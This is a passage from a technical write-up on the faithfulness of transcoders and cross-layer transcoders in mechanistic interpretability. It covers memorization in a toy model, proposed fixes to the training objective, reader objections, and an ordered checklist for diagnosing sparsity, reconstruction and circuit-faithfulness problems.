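*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can learn the wrong computation even without cross-layer connections. The toy model takes the absolute value of each input coordinate, and a transcoder can reproduce this exactly with one latent for positive values of each coordinate and one for negative values. When Olah repeated one data point, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, throughout the training data, the transcoder learned a latent for that point, although the model applies the same computation to every point.

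The correct solution has three active latents on the repeated point, and the memorizing latent replaces all three. If each active latent adds λ to the penalty, this lowers the penalty by 2λ each time the point appears. The average reduction is therefore proportional to λ times the point's frequency, which matches Olah's finding that memorization depended on this product. The MIT license also appears very often in web text and code, so the same effect may have contributed to the CLT's account of it, though the penalty would favor memorization in per-layer transcoders too.

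As a remedy, Olah proposes penalizing the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, which takes little compute to estimate using random vectors. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorizing latent but left some of the other latents slightly rotated. Olah does not expect an exact match between the Jacobians to be desirable in a real model, where superposition adds irrelevant detail to the Jacobian.

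### Proposed remedies and objections

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to the CLT objective that they had not tested. One is to penalize large differences in L0 between layers, though this could force latents into layers that do little. Another is to use the summed norm, which made little difference to L0 across layers in Hansen's informal trial. They also propose an auxiliary loss that rewards latents for following the activity of the model's own neurons at each layer.

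The most practical suggestion may be to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. A latent could still skip steps within its five layers, but not across the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues had tried similar windows in crosscoders to save compute. The loss changed steadily with the width of the window, so no particular width gave most of the benefit for little compute. They did not measure whether narrower windows made circuits more faithful.

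Readers of the original post raised two main objections. One reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test with inputs other than +1 and −1. The 12-latent lookup table described above fails such a test. Suppose each latent multiplies the four inputs by their signs in the pattern it recognizes, adds the results, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU. For *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1, the toy model computes *e* = 2, so *i* = 1, but the lookup table predicts *i* = 0. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two methods of multiplication can always give the same answer by different steps.

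Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function, and that the license example might show only that the CLT missed one feature. Lange answered that the purpose of a CLT is to show how the model reached its answer, and that the training objective makes such omissions systematic. The toy model supports the first point, but showing that the omissions are systematic would take more than one detailed case from a language model.

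### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first in this list, and a failure at one step is worth fixing before moving to the next.

1. Measure L0 on new text with the final thresholds in place, both in total and by layer, and count dead latents and very frequent ones. If L0 has moved away from its training value, recalibrate the thresholds. If many latents are dead, lower L0 more slowly during training or strengthen the loss that revives them. If many fire on more than 10% of tokens, add a penalty on frequency.
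2. Train at about half and twice the planned L0 as well, and compare $c_{\text{dec}}$ and, where labeled data exist, sparse probing. If the planned value is below the elbow, raise *k* or lower λ and retrain from a high L0. If BatchTopK gets worse quickly at high L0, try JumpReLU. For transcoders and crosscoders, treat $c_{\text{dec}}$ only as a warning sign, since nobody has validated it there.
3. Measure FVU for each layer and the language model's loss with the reconstructions in place. If a few layers of a TopK CLT have most of the error, check the scaling of the targets and select latents across layers. If FVU is low but the loss is still high, train on the model's final predictions as well.
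4. In a crosscoder that compares models, apply latent scaling before interpreting any exclusive latent. If an L1 crosscoder produces many false ones, switch to BatchTopK.
5. For circuits, compare replacement and completeness scores at the same L0. Then replace the MLPs one at a time, all together with clean inputs, and all together with each layer receiving the errors of earlier ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that a perfectly faithful replacement would give similar results in all three cases. If only the last is poor, train with those errors present.
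6. Trace the same prompts with per-layer transcoders and switch off the intermediate latents that they show. If this changes the model's output but the CLT has no matching latent, limit how many layers its latents can write to, or apply the penalty to each decoder vector separately. Remove repeated passages from the training data too. If the step is still missing, use per-layer transcoders for that circuit.
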